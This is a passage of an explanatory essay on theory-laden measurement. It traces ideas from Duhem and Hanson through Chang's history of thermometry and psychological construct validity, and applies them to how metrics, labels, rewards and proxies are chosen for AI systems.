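# Theory-laden measurement and the choice of metrics for AI systems

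## What a measurement assumes

A measurement is theory-laden when its meaning or its reliability depends on theoretical assumptions. A nurse who reads the height of a mercury column as a temperature of 39 °C relies on assumptions about mercury, glass, heat and the human body. Philosophers of science have argued about this dependence since the early twentieth century, first in physics and later in psychology and economics.

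Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score well on metrics, and also use metrics to decide which systems to keep. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system or its effects into a score, such as the share of answers that match a recorded answer, the number of clicks, the rating a person gives to a reply, or the score on a test. A metric measures something of interest, such as accuracy or helpfulness, only under certain assumptions, just as the height of mercury in a thermometer measures temperature only under certain assumptions.

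Many of these assumptions are unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) counts a claim among the assumptions of a reading if the claim's falsity would undermine the use of the reading, whether or not the user endorses the claim or has heard of it. By that test, the nurse depends on the law of thermal expansion even if she never learned it.

### From Duhem to Feyerabend

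In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experimenter needs theory both to regulate an instrument and to interpret its readings. The experimenter works with the physical apparatus on the bench, but reasons about a schematic apparatus supplied by theory. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson (1965) quotes Duhem's illustration in *Patterns of Discovery*. A visitor to a laboratory sees a swinging iron bar with a mirror on it that throws a spot of light back and forth along a scale. When the visitor asks what the experimenter is doing, he replies that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire. Nothing in view looks like resistance, and the visitor would need a course in electricity to understand the answer.

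Duhem argued that a prediction follows from a whole group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. His example was an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had supposed that the light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. No such bands appeared on his photographic plate, and he declared Neumann wrong. Duhem pointed out that Wiener had also assumed that the chemical effect on the plate indicates the intensity of the light, and that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures this intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that the same result is consistent with Neumann's hypothesis if intensity is measured by mean potential energy instead.

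Duhem meant this analysis for physics. He thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root and watches which movements stop could, with discipline, keep theory out of the report, but that one who uses a galvanometer relies on the theories of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, other writers had extended his analysis to history and theology by 1913. He accepted that the extension had some legitimacy but declined to pursue it himself.

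Hanson coined the word "theory-laden" to describe seeing. He imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler, who held that the earth moves, and Tycho Brahe, who held that the sun does, watching the dawn together. The same light reaches their eyes, but Tycho sees a moving sun rise above the horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson thought that each man's knowledge is part of his seeing, not an interpretation he adds after taking in a yellow disc. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew on a psychology experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. The subjects reported an ordinary red four until repeated showings unsettled them.

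How much this proves is doubtful. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson switches between two senses of "see", receiving a visual stimulus and interpreting it. Tycho and Kepler see the same thing in the first sense but not in the second, and little mystery remains once a reader separates the two. Norton makes the same complaint about Kuhn. Expectation can distort a report, as the card experiment shows, but the participants did eventually correct theirs.

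Paul Feyerabend moved the argument from perception to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* summarises his view that theories determine what observation sentences mean, so the same sentence can make incompatible statements under different theories. On this view, "mass" means something different in Newton's physics than in Einstein's. He concluded that sufficiently different theories share no observation statement that could decide between them.

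Norton answers with cases in which scientists did decide. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. In still water light travels at c/n, where c is its speed in empty space and n is the refractive index of water. When the water flows at speed v in the direction of the light, the light gains only v(1 − 1/n²), which for water is a little over two fifths of v. Fizeau took the figure as a sign that moving water partly drags along the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Einstein's rule for combining velocities gives the same figure without an ether. Both sides could use the result because it rests on refraction, rates of flow and the shift of interference fringes, which neither side disputed. Norton calls this "winding back", meaning that the investigator moves back along the chain from object to report until the description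 contains no contested terms. Some theory always remains in the description, but it need not be the theory being tested.

The effects on perception and on meaning both occur in AI, since people with expectations rate chatbot replies, and two raters can mean different things by "harmful". Duhem's point about instruments applies more widely, because it holds even where nobody looks and nobody disputes a word. When two detectors in the United States registered a gravitational wave in 2015, a statistical analysis established that their signals coincided and put the chance that noise alone would produce so strong an event at under two in a million. That figure depends heavily on theory even though nobody judged the signals by eye, and the same is true of the clicks a server logs.

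### Indication, outcome and model

More recent philosophy of measurement has terms for the difference between the spot of light and the resistance. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, distinguishes a concrete process, in which an object, an instrument and an environment interact, from a theoretical or statistical representation of that process. The concrete process ends in an indication, which is the final state of the instrument, such as the position of a pointer or a mark on a multiple-choice form. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object, often of the form "quantity Q of object O has value q, with uncertainty U".

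Inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model, a simplified account of how the object, the instrument and their surroundings produced the indication. Accounts of measurement that centre on this step are called "model-based". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes Luca Mari, a specialist in metrology (the science of measurement), who holds that a result is "meaningful only in the context of a metrological model".

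A surveyor's tape shows how this works. Suppose that the maker of a 30 m steel tape standardised it at 20 °C, so that its marks are the right distance apart at that temperature. On a hot afternoon a surveyor stretches the tape between two pegs, and the far peg lines up with the 30 m mark. The steel is now at 35 °C, and steel lengthens by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of its length for each degree. The tape has therefore grown by

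30 m × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per °C × 15 °C = 0.0054 m,

or 5.4 mm. The marks have moved apart, so the 30 m mark lies 30.0054 m from the zero mark, and the pegs are that far apart too. In general, with r for the reading, α for the expansion per degree and T for the temperature of the tape in °C, the distance is

L = r[1 + α(T − 20)].

Tal calls this kind of relation a calibration function. It connects the quantity, the indication and any outside influence on the instrument. A different model gives a different function, so the same reading leads to a different length.

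| Model of the measurement | Outcome from a reading of 30.0000 m |
|---|---|
| Heat does not affect the tape | The pegs are 30.0000 m apart |
| The tape is at 30 °C | The pegs are 30.0036 m apart |
| The tape is at 35 °C | The pegs are 30.0054 m apart |
| The tape lies along a beam of the same steel, both are at 35 °C, and the surveyor wants the beam's length at 20 °C | The beam is 30.0000 m long |

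The last row has the same number as the first, but for a different reason. The tape and the beam have expanded in the same proportion, so the two corrections cancel. Here the surveyor has changed her mind about which quantity she wants to measure, but not about the tape.

The correction adds its own uncertainties. A thermometer in the air may not show the temperature of steel that has been lying in the sun, and an error of 2 °C shifts the result by about 0.7 mm. The expansion coefficient comes from other experiments, which relied on their own models.

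None of this makes length a matter of taste. Model-based accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement describes them, ask that a model fit the background theory of the quantity, and that outcomes agree across instruments, environments and models. A sound laser rangefinder would side with the third row of the table against the first. (The laser needs a model too, and how theories and instruments can support one another without arguing in a circle is an old problem in its own right.)

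Scientists can also agree on an instrument's indications but disagree about what it measures. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test for gases: trap a sample over water in a graduated tube, add what chemists now call nitric oxide, and note how far the water level changes. Priestley believed the change showed how much phlogiston, a supposed principle of burning, the gas contained. Lavoisier came to interpret it as the amount of free oxygen. They still reported the same water levels, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory and observation.

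Models do the same work where there is no apparatus at all. Psychologists who test English comprehension with right-or-wrong questions can use the Rasch model, which relates the probability p of a correct answer to the person's ability θ and the difficulty b of the question:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ − b.

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a chance of about 73 per cent. Seven correct answers on a hard questionnaire therefore indicate more ability than seven on an easy one of the same length. Comprehension is a construct, an attribute that a theory describes and nobody can observe directly. Even if people's answers closely fit the equation behind these probabilities, the questions might measure patience or practice with tests instead of comprehension. Psychologists need separate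 evidence that the questions measure comprehension. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

### Instrument, quantity and what matters

Some of the assumptions in these examples are about how the instrument works, such as how much steel expands per degree, or that nitric oxide reacts with the gas in the tube. Others are about what the quantity is, such as whether it is the beam's length now or its length at 20 °C, or whether it is phlogiston or oxygen. Duhem distinguished the theories that justify using a thermometer or galvanometer from those that give meaning to temperature and electric current. People also make assumptions about what matters when they decide that a quantity is worth measuring, how accurate the result has to be, and which errors they will accept. A difference of 5.4 mm doesn't matter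 to a farmer fencing a field, but it may matter to an engineer fitting a bridge span.

The distinction matters because each kind of assumption calls for a different remedy. A second instrument can expose a mistaken assumption about the first, but it is little help to someone who has chosen the wrong quantity, since two accurate tapes will give the same length even if nobody needed it. Whether a length was worth knowing is also a question that no instrument can settle.

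The claim that measurement needs theory is different from the claim that it needs values, meaning judgements about what is good, important or acceptable. The slogan "every measurement embeds a theory about what matters" confuses the two, because something can matter for a theory or to a person. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the weight of the stone, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time of each swing. Each man records what matters in his physics, and doing so does not involve judging anything good or bad.

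It is now widely accepted that measurement needs theory. Tal reports that contemporary scholarship treats measurement as "theory-dependent by default", and that more accurate measurements need richer theory, as in the example of the tape. An encyclopedia article, *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, argues instead that the mathematical study of how numbers represent properties assumes no substantive scientific laws, so measurement modelled this way does not need theory. That seems right about the mathematics of scales, but it does not help the surveyor, who already has a scale and wants to know how far apart the pegs are.

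The thesis about values is much more contested. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" accept that values guide the choice of research topics and the protection of human subjects, but deny that values belong in the results. Their position is easy to defend for the distance between two pegs, because the farmer and the engineer can accept the same 30.0054 m even though they care about different things. It is harder to defend for well-being. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that ethical considerations bear on the validity of a well-being questionnaire no less than reproducibility does, because a person who rejects its picture of a good life has a reason to reject the score as a measure of well-being. The case for values is therefore stronger for some quantities than for others, and many of the quantities that AI developers would like to measure, such as helpfulness, harm and fairness, are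 more like well-being than like length.

### Labels, rewards and proxies

Most modern AI systems are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose an objective, which is the metric that training pushes the system to maximise or minimise. A training program then repeatedly runs the system on some examples, computes the objective, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would improve the result, and moves every parameter a little in the better direction. After enough repetitions, the system usually scores well on the objective. The calculation does not take into account anything the developers wanted but left out of the objective.

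In supervised learning, each example has a label, a recorded answer that the system should reproduce. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For an email filter that learns from the "report spam" button, it is whether the user pressed the button. A common measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. If the filter gives a 70 per cent chance of a report to a message that the user did report, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If training then raises the probability to 80 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.22. Training lowers the average loss over millions of messages.

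The button press is an indication, and "This message is spam" is a measurement outcome. Inferring the second from the first assumes that people press the button for junk and fraud, not for a newsletter they signed up for and grew tired of. The arithmetic is the same whether or not this assumption is true.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward instead of a recorded answer. The reward is a number that scores the action or its result, such as points in a game or the share of tests that code passes. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no simple program can compute the score, as with the quality of an essay, developers often use human judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to supply it.

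Labels and rewards are often proxies, which are metrics that people use in place of something they value but do not measure directly. The spam reports, for example, stand in for unwanted mail. When the thing people value is a construct, the procedure or recorded variable they choose to stand for it is its operationalisation. That choice matters more in training than in surveying, because training changes the system to suit the objective. The surveyor's model of the tape does not move the pegs, and she can redo the sum when she finds her mistake. A filter trained on spam reports from bored subscribers will send newsletters to the junk folder, and it will score better than a rival when a developer compares the two on the same reports.

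## How a quantity and its instruments are settled together

The surveyor who corrected her steel tape for heat needed a thermometer, and an ordinary thermometer also works by expansion. Mercury in a bulb expands as it warms and rises in a narrow tube. The maker marks its level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking that assumption would require warming mercury in equal steps of temperature, which takes a thermometer that already works.

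Thermometers filled with different liquids can give very different readings. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examined this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book reproduce a comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agree at 0° and 100°. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50°, the alcohol thermometer reads 44° and the water thermometer 26°. Each tube has evenly spaced marks, so at most one of the three liquids can expand evenly with temperature.

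Philosophers call the difficulty of linking a theoretical quantity to the procedures that count as measuring it the problem of coordination. An investigator wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. To infer X from Y, she needs a law, X = f(Y). But to find f by experiment, she would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which she doesn't have until she knows f.

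### Four answers

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the most drastic answer in 1927. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement quotes. Under this view, called operationalism, length by ruler and length by timed light pulses are strictly two quantities, and so are mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature. The readings of the three thermometers in the bath then don't conflict, because each thermometer measures a different quantity.

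Defining a quantity by the operation that measures it has serious drawbacks. On this view, the operation can never mismeasure the quantity, and a physicist who replaces a mercury thermometer with an electrical one is measuring a different quantity. Bridgman softened the view by allowing one name for several operations whose results agree within experimental error. He also warned against assuming that the results will still agree when someone extends the concept to a new range, and the high-temperature thermometers discussed later support his warning.

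Conventionalists hold that questions about equal degrees have no answer until scientists choose a standard. The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people had picked a standard liquid. The logical positivist philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the same point about length. A surveyor assumes that her measuring rod stays the same length when she carries it across a field. But a force that stretched every object in the same place equally would be undetectable, so no experiment can verify the assumption. Reichenbach concluded that the assumption is a "coordinative definition", a rule that ties the word "length" to a procedure, and so is neither true nor false. People can still have a reason for choosing a particular rule, such as that it makes the laws of physics simplest. But the account fits the history badly, because scientists have repeatedly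 replaced their standards in response to experimental results.

Realists say that a bath has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and that a good thermometer comes close to the true value. This view makes sense of words like "error" and "accuracy" and explains why different kinds of instruments often agree. But realism alone does not settle which thermometer to trust. The problem of coordination is worst for realists, because they have to find out which thermometer liquid gives the true temperature, while operationalists and conventionalists do not.

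Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defend a fourth position, a form of coherentism, which holds that beliefs support one another and none needs to be certain on its own. On their account, scientists answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" together and in stages, and improving one answer helps with the other. Van Fraassen argues that the process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of all assumptions. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how the stages went.

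### From warm hands to the steam point

People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid without a numbered scale, shows the same level throughout the basin.

People first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter. Chang calls the relation between the old standard, sensation, and the new one, the thermoscope, a "principle of respect". A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to count as a measure of the same thing, but it may overrule the old one in particular cases. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel cooler in summer than in winter although they are warmer.

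A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standards. The NYU notes list more than twenty proposed fixed points from about 1600 to 1771, including melting butter, the heat of blood, the first night frost and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermoscope can rule out the worst of these, since it shows whether the fluid stands at the same level in a cellar in July as in January.

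Boiling water seemed a better candidate, but the best thermometers of the eighteenth century gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to resolve this. Atmospheric pressure caused some of the variation, and the committee could specify a standard pressure. But the boiling temperature also depended on how the water boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, and spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the air out. The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one.

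Henry Cavendish, who served on the committee, recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above the water. This worked. When François Marcet heated water to over 105 °C in 1842, he found the steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. The method worked partly by luck, because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Around 1880, John Aitken found that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

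*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) quotes Chang's summary that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured". Experimenters manufactured them by controlling vessels, pressure and the position of the thermometer bulb, without needing to agree on why water boils. They disagreed about that for most of the nineteenth century.

### Regnault's test

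Fixing two points on a thermometer's scale still left open which fluid to use. De Luc tried to settle this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, or 40° on his 80-degree scale. At a calculated 40°, his mercury thermometer read 38.6°, his alcohol thermometer 33.7° and his water thermometer 19.2°. He declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

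The argument assumes that warming a given amount of water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton, the English chemist, disagreed and held that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc calculated. René-Just Haüy, working from a different theory of heat, held that it was lower. De Luc couldn't settle the dispute with his experiment, because to interpret the results he already needed to know whether the heat required per degree was constant.

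In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this test "comparability". Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, against an air thermometer, which tracks temperature by the pressure of enclosed air. The NYU notes give his results, in degrees Celsius:

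| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Both mercury thermometers read exactly 100° when the air thermometer did, but their readings diverged at higher temperatures. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one of which held air at about three quarters of the other's pressure at 0 °C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3° up to about 340 °C.

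The test's only assumption about temperature is that a body has just one in a given situation. It needs no theory of heat, so Dalton and Haüy could both have accepted the result. If two mercury thermometers disagree at 350°, the test shows that at least one is wrong, but two air thermometers that agree might both be wrong in the same way. When Regnault filled a thermometer with a gaseous sulphur compound instead of air, its reading differed from the air thermometer's by nearly 3° at around 320 °C. So although air thermometers agree with each other, not all gases behave alike. Regnault could also have gone on varying the apparatus forever. Granados Mateo points out that he had no final proof, and that at some stage a trained experimenter had to judge the agreement good enough to build on.

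Regnault's apparatus even contained mercury thermometers, which he used to estimate the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb. This was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and because mercury and air thermometers agreed well at the moderate temperatures in the tubes.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Scientists start from an existing standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and may then use the better one to correct the first. In The HPS Podcast's interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he says, "The foundation is never indubitable, the foundation is provisional."

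The word comes from mathematics, where a procedure may turn a rough guess into a better one and then repeat. The NYU notes include an example from thermometry. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel he poured them into had a temperature of its own and changed the result. Chang's remedy is to start the vessel at a guess, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat the experiment. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 60°, and that the vessel takes up a quarter as much heat per degree as they do. If the vessel starts at temperature v, the mixture settles at

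(60 + 0.25v) / 1.25.

A first guess of 50° gives 58°. Starting the vessel at 58° gives 59.6°, and the next round gives 59.92°. The experimenter needs to know neither the 60 nor the quarter. He stops when the vessel and the mixture agree. (The repetition does nothing about a faulty thermometer, though, and if the thermometer reads 2° too high throughout, he will settle on 62°.)

Chang distinguishes two ways a later stage can improve on an earlier one. In enrichment, scientists keep the old system and add to it, as when they put a numerical scale on a thermoscope. In self-correction, they change the system because of what they found by using it. Chang compares this to examining his scratched glasses while wearing them, since he can see well enough through them to notice the scratches.

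The link to thermodynamics is a case of self-correction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that mentioned no particular fluid. He first based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and then revised it in the light of James Joule's work on energy. An engine takes heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives the remainder, Q₂, to a cold body. For an ideal engine that wastes nothing, the ratio of the two heats depends only on the two temperatures, so Thomson's later scale sets

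T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so experimenters can't apply the definition directly. But it implies that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow the scale exactly, so Joule and Thomson tested how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a porous plug and measured the small change in its temperature, which would be zero for an ideal gas. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with Thomson's scale.

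The method is still circular, because an experimenter has to read the small temperature change on an existing thermometer. Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier dealt with this by iteration. They took the gas thermometer's reading as a first approximation to absolute temperature, used it to calculate how far the gas departs from the ideal, and corrected the reading. The circularity causes little error because the correction is small. If the correction is 0.2° and the provisional scale is wrong by 1 per cent, the correction is wrong by only about 0.002°.

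Philosophers disagree about what all this achieved. Chang argues that scientists cannot judge progress in practice by closeness to the truth, because nobody can compare a scale with temperature independently of measurement. They judge a new standard by other virtues, such as precision, consistency and scope. Isaac accepts the history but thinks Chang concedes too much. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of particles in a liquid, the fall of charged oil drops and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories and gave similar values. Isaac argues that such agreement must depend partly on the world, because people can redefine a category until their results fit it but cannot redefine the distance between two numbers. He calls the agreement "incontrovertible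 evidence" of stable points in nature, however those points are interpreted in later theories.

Instruments that share a bias will agree on a wrong number, and their agreement alone doesn't reveal how large the bias is. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury. According to the NYU notes, a thermocouple, which measures temperature by an electric current and which he had checked against an air thermometer, gave −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. The modern value is about −38.8 °C, so the readings were much closer to one another than to the correct temperature. Isaac can fairly reply that mercury does freeze at a fixed temperature and that Pouillet found it to within about two degrees.

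### Using a thermometer to test thermal expansion

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin describes a test that seems completely circular. An experimenter wants to test whether objects expand when their temperature rises, and her only thermometer is a mercury one. It works only if mercury expands when its temperature rises, so using it presupposes the hypothesis.

Franklin (2015) argues in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* that an experimenter testing the law of thermal expansion can calibrate her mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer. The gas thermometer keeps gas in a fixed space and tracks its pressure, so its operation does not depend on that law. She puts both thermometers in a series of baths and records the mercury's height at each gas reading. She has then checked that mercury expands and no longer has to assume it. She still relies on assumptions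 about gases and pressure, which this experiment does not test, and she will need another instrument if someone later tests them.

The original experiment also tests more than it seems to. Franklin adds that describing an experiment in a theory's terms does not guarantee a result that suits the theory. Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, and even an uncalibrated mercury thermometer can show this. A test that uses a mercury thermometer can therefore refute the general claim that everything expands when heated, but the thermometer alone cannot show that mercury is the exception.

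Calibration works because only one hypothesis is in doubt and other parts of physics can be used to check it. Thomas Kuhn described a harder case, in which a whole theory was in doubt. Dalton's atomic theory implied that elements combine by weight in simple whole-number proportions. A given weight of carbon, for example, combines with twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. When Dalton proposed the law, some of the best measurements contradicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement, chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law and treating departures from it as errors. Kuhn concluded that scientists usually accept a theory first and then use it to learn how to measure, and that they rarely get from measurements to a theory.

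A chemist who found a ratio of 1.8 would now look for a leak or an impure sample. If she also threw away every result that wasn't a whole number, no measurement could ever count against Dalton. But chemists could infer from the law only that there was a mistake to find. The law could not guarantee that purer samples and tighter vessels would move the ratios towards whole numbers in one compound after another. If the ratios had stayed scattered as technique improved, chemists would have had reason to doubt the law. Kuhn himself thought that increasingly precise measurement helps overturn theories by revealing discrepancies that nobody can remove, which count against a theory once a rival can account for them.

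### Experiments that rivals can share

If Feyerabend was right that such rivals share no observation statements, even persistent discrepancies could not decide between them. Franklin answers him with an experiment that Newtonians and Einsteinians can both carry out. The experimenter puts a compressed spring between two balls, releases it, and keeps the pair if the balls fly apart at equal speeds. A Newtonian will say that the balls have the same constant mass, and an Einsteinian that they have the same mass at rest, but both will pick the same pair. The experimenter then leaves one ball at rest, fires the other at it at speed V so that they collide without losing energy, and measures the angle θ between their paths afterwards.

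In Newton's physics, for equal masses, the two final velocities add up to the original velocity (conservation of momentum), and their squares add up to its square (conservation of energy). By Pythagoras's theorem the paths form a right angle, whatever the speed. In Einstein's physics the angle is smaller. If the balls leave symmetrically on either side of the original line,

cos θ = (γ − 1) / (γ + 3), where γ = 1 / √(1 − V²/c²)

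and c is the speed of light. At four fifths of the speed of light γ is 5/3, cos θ is 1/7 and the angle is about 82°. Physicists have done the experiment with protons, and the angle is less than 90°.

Both sides accept the clocks, rulers and some way to track a proton that the procedure relies on. Both sides also accept what Fizeau's measurement of light in flowing water relies on.

The philosopher Ioannis Votsis wants something stronger, evidence that people can observe without any interference from their theories. *Theory-ladenness* (Votsis 2018) proposes an experiment with twenty scientists from one field and twenty laypeople. The scientists choose twelve images from their instruments, such as electron microscope pictures, in three sets that range from easy to hard to tell apart. All forty people copy all twelve images by hand. Each person then matches the 480 drawings, shown in random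 order, to the originals. Nobody has to describe the images, so a biologist doesn't need to use a term like "mitochondrion". Similar matches from both groups would suggest that the scientists can still see what laypeople see. Votsis expects any serious difference to appear only in the hardest set.

He then argues that the best explanation for such agreement would be that the judgements are true. The participants work alone, so they cannot have negotiated a common answer, and people could hardly predict events as well as they do if most of their observations were false. His paper describes a plan and reports no results. A success would count against the idea that expertise changes what a person sees, which was Hanson's point about Tycho and Kepler. It would not help with thermometers, because De Luc, Dalton and Haüy could all see where the mercury stood but disagreed about how to get from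 its height to a temperature.

### When theory-laden measurement can correct itself

Comparing instruments can reveal a fault only if they don't all share it. Regnault could find faults in his mercury thermometers by comparing them because their glass differed, but no number of them could have revealed a fault in mercury itself. Six alcohol thermometers may share whatever is wrong with alcohol, much as six raters who learned from the same handbook may share its mistakes. A gas thermometer would be a better check on them than a seventh alcohol thermometer because it depends on different assumptions.

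Agreement between two instruments is evidence that they respond to the same thing when they could easily have disagreed. Thermometers containing different liquids will agree at 0 °C and 100 °C if their makers set the marks there, so a match at those points is no evidence. If they also agree at 340 °C, far outside the range in which anyone had set the marks, that is good evidence.

The apparatus must also be able to register a failed prediction. Franklin describes a Fermilab experiment on neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. Physicists' rule of thumb at the time was that an interacting neutrino would turn into a charged particle called a muon, and the original design recorded an event only if a muon appeared. A newer theory predicted events, called neutral currents, in which the neutrino stays a neutrino and produces no muon. The original design would have discarded all of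 these events, so its data would have kept agreeing with the rule. After talking to theorists, the team changed the condition for recording an event, and the experiment became one of the first to discover neutral currents.

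## Where values enter a measurement

Alfred Binet's early twentieth-century intelligence scale for schoolchildren first won trust because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Psychologists later came to trust the scores over the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, compare this with the way thermometers replaced the sense of touch. They write that if a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that he is stupid, psychologists who find no fault in the testing will believe the score and look for whatever held back his schoolwork or misled his teachers.

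People use words like "intelligent", "poor" and "well" partly to praise, to pity or to claim help, so a dispute about how to measure these attributes can also be a dispute about what people ought to care about. De Luc and Dalton's disagreement about how to measure temperature was different, because neither thought the answer depended on whether heat is good.

Well-being is the clearest example. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova finds three conceptions of it among psychologists. Some define well-being as a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, and sample people's feelings as they go about their lives. Others define it as satisfaction with one's life overall, and ask people for a single judgement. A third group defines it as flourishing, and asks about competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. An exhausted parent of a newborn might score badly on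 feelings but very well on meaning.

Researchers can also measure poverty in several ways, and a family can be poor by one measure but not by another. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, mention an income below $2 a day, an income below two thirds of the national median, and a table of indicators that also covers clean water, electricity, education and housing.

### Four accounts of validity

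Psychologists can't check a test of anxiety against anxiety itself, which is another case of the problem of coordination. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against everything a theory of anxiety predicts. They used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

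They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition would not produce that pattern, so anxiety becomes the better interpretation.

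When a prediction fails, the researcher faces Duhem's difficulty. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. Cronbach and Meehl let a test's developer blame the theory if he then finds a better one and gathers fresh data. They are stricter with clinicians, who should stop relying on the test until someone has resolved the conflict.

They also preferred to estimate how valid a test is rather than declare it valid or invalid. Suppose that researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory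 problem that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent of that variation reflects creativity. The true share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have done this kind of work, and concludes that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

In 1989, the American psychometrician Samuel Messick broadened validity to mean one overall judgement of whether evidence and theory support both the interpretation of test scores and the actions people take because of them. Validity then depends partly on the consequences of testing, although Messick did not think that every bad consequence makes a test invalid. Suppose a mathematics test full of long word problems keeps recent immigrants out of an engineering course. The harm counts against the test's validity because the score partly reflects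 reading skill. If the applicants instead did badly because their school had no mathematics teacher, the test may be measuring correctly, and the problem to fix is at the school.

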